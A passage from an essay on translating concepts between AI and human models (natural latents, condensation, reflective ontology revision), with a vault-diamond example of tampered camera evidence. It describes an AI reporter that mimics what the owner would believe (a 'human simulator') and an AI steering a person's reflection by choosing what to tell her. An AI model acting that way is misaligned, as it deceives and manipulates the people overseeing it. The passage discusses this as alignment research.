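If concepts are variables in models, an AI might be able to translate them without a theory of reference, by comparing its model with a human's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) studies when such a translation must exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about a pair of observables, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable has to account for the whole connection between the observables, so that X₁ and X₂ are independent once we know its value. Alice wants to be sure that Bob's variable determines hers, whichever variable he uses.

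Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure exactly when X₁ alone and X₂ alone each determine her variable. She needs this extra condition because Bob is allowed to use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable, and whichever he uses has to determine hers. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets all these conditions a *natural latent*. Temperature is approximately one for a gas in equilibrium. We can find the temperature by measuring either of two distant parts of the gas, and once we know it, learning about the molecules in one part gives us almost no more information about those in the other.

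In the vault, let X₁ be the video and X₂ the result of a scratch test on whatever is on the pedestal. If nobody tampers with the camera, either one shows whether the diamond is there, so D is a natural latent and any AI that fits the theorem's assumptions has a variable that determines it. In the earlier 1,000 scenes, the diamond is missing from 500 and tampering hides this in 20, so the video leaves 0.122 bits of uncertainty about D, out of 1 bit. The theorem allows for approximation and guarantees that the AI's variable leaves at most about 0.24 bits. But this limits only the average mismatch. An AI that used the video as its variable would satisfy the guarantee and still be wrong in all 20 tampered scenes, which are the kind of exception the vault's search looks for.

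Even an exact translation between two models doesn't show what either model is about. It could match Oscar's "water" with Twin Oscar's, although externalists hold that the two words refer to different liquids.

*Condensation*, Abram Demski's 2025 review of a theory by Sam Eisenstat, describes another result about translation. The theory treats organising information like stocking an enquiry desk with notebooks. A clerk has to fetch every notebook relevant to a visitor's questions, and the aim is to minimise the total amount of text. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so giving differential equations their own notebook saves text. Eisenstat proved that any two approximately efficient ways of organising the same information contain approximately equivalent latent variables. These variables needn't be definable in terms of the concepts people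 started with, which is useful if a new theory introduces something new.

Both results require the agents to share some variables from the start. In *condensation and relevance*, Demski gives the example of scientific instrument readings, and notes that the agents must agree that these variables exist, though not on every question about them. So the owner and the AI must mean the same thing by "the result of the scratch test" before either theorem can help translate "diamond". Hybrid theories had the same problem when the AI had to translate "scratches glass".

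### Who decides how a concept changes

Demski agrees with Wentworth about the pointers problem but doubts that people should solve it by imposing a general rule for matching models. People have often discovered that something they valued wasn't part of the world, and they have ways of coping. He proposes that an AI learn how people revise their ontologies and follow the revisions they would endorse, which may differ from the ones they would actually make.

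He explains the difference with a stronger version of the ghost case, in which a community's morality rests on keeping its ancestors' ghosts happy. That is why its members are honest, work hard and don't murder their relatives. If someone's belief in ghosts mattered less, the AI could treat the ghosts as absent and help with everything else she values. But for this community, learning that the ghosts don't exist would remove the stated reason for most of what people do. The AI might be able to predict their reaction exactly, but they don't trust in advance that it would be a good one, and would want time and perhaps help to think it through.

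Even a small habit can be hard to reinterpret. People who light incense for ghosts may also do it to fit in with their neighbours or because they like the smell. Each motive would give the AI a different reason to keep supplying incense.

Demski applies the same approach to things that exist but don't match a person's concept well. Suppose five symptoms of depression tend to occur together. A model that connects every pair of symptoms needs 10 links, while one with a single hidden cause needs only five, so people find it convenient to posit a hidden variable called "depression". Many psychologists think there is no hidden cause and the symptoms keep one another going. An AI that tracked all the symptoms and their links might have no variable for depression, and a patient might be unable to follow its model. The AI still shouldn't convince her that her depression is gone.

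Demski suggests using an estimate of the patient's depression that she herself considers more accurate than her own. She might already defer in this way to a psychiatrist who has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression, even without understanding the theory.

Demski's proposal gives people more authority than the causal standard does. A causal theorist would examine past cases of depression and report whether they share a nature, whatever patients thought of the result. Under Demski's proposal, patients could decide that the pattern of symptoms was what they had always cared about. The brewer could likewise let chemists settle what "water" refers to, as Kripke thinks speakers implicitly did, or decide for herself, as Searle would allow. This flexibility makes the AI's task harder, because it has to predict the outcome of reflection that nobody has carried out.

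Wentworth replied that some cases do need this sort of reflection, but that a general method for matching models probably exists if it is allowed to fail openly. For "ghost", it would return an error instead of the nearest wrong match. It seems sensible for the AI to use such a method for "tree" and "diamond", and to ask people to reflect when the method returns an error.

Neither part of that arrangement solves the problem in the vault. If the owner endorses whichever reporter has the best record on her labels, she will choose the human simulator. She would change her mind if she learned which of her labels were wrong. But to work out what she would endorse after learning the truth, the developers must already know which of the AI's variables represents the truth.

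The AI can also influence her reflection. If it chooses what to tell her about ghosts, and in what order, it may lead her to endorse whichever revision it can most easily satisfy.
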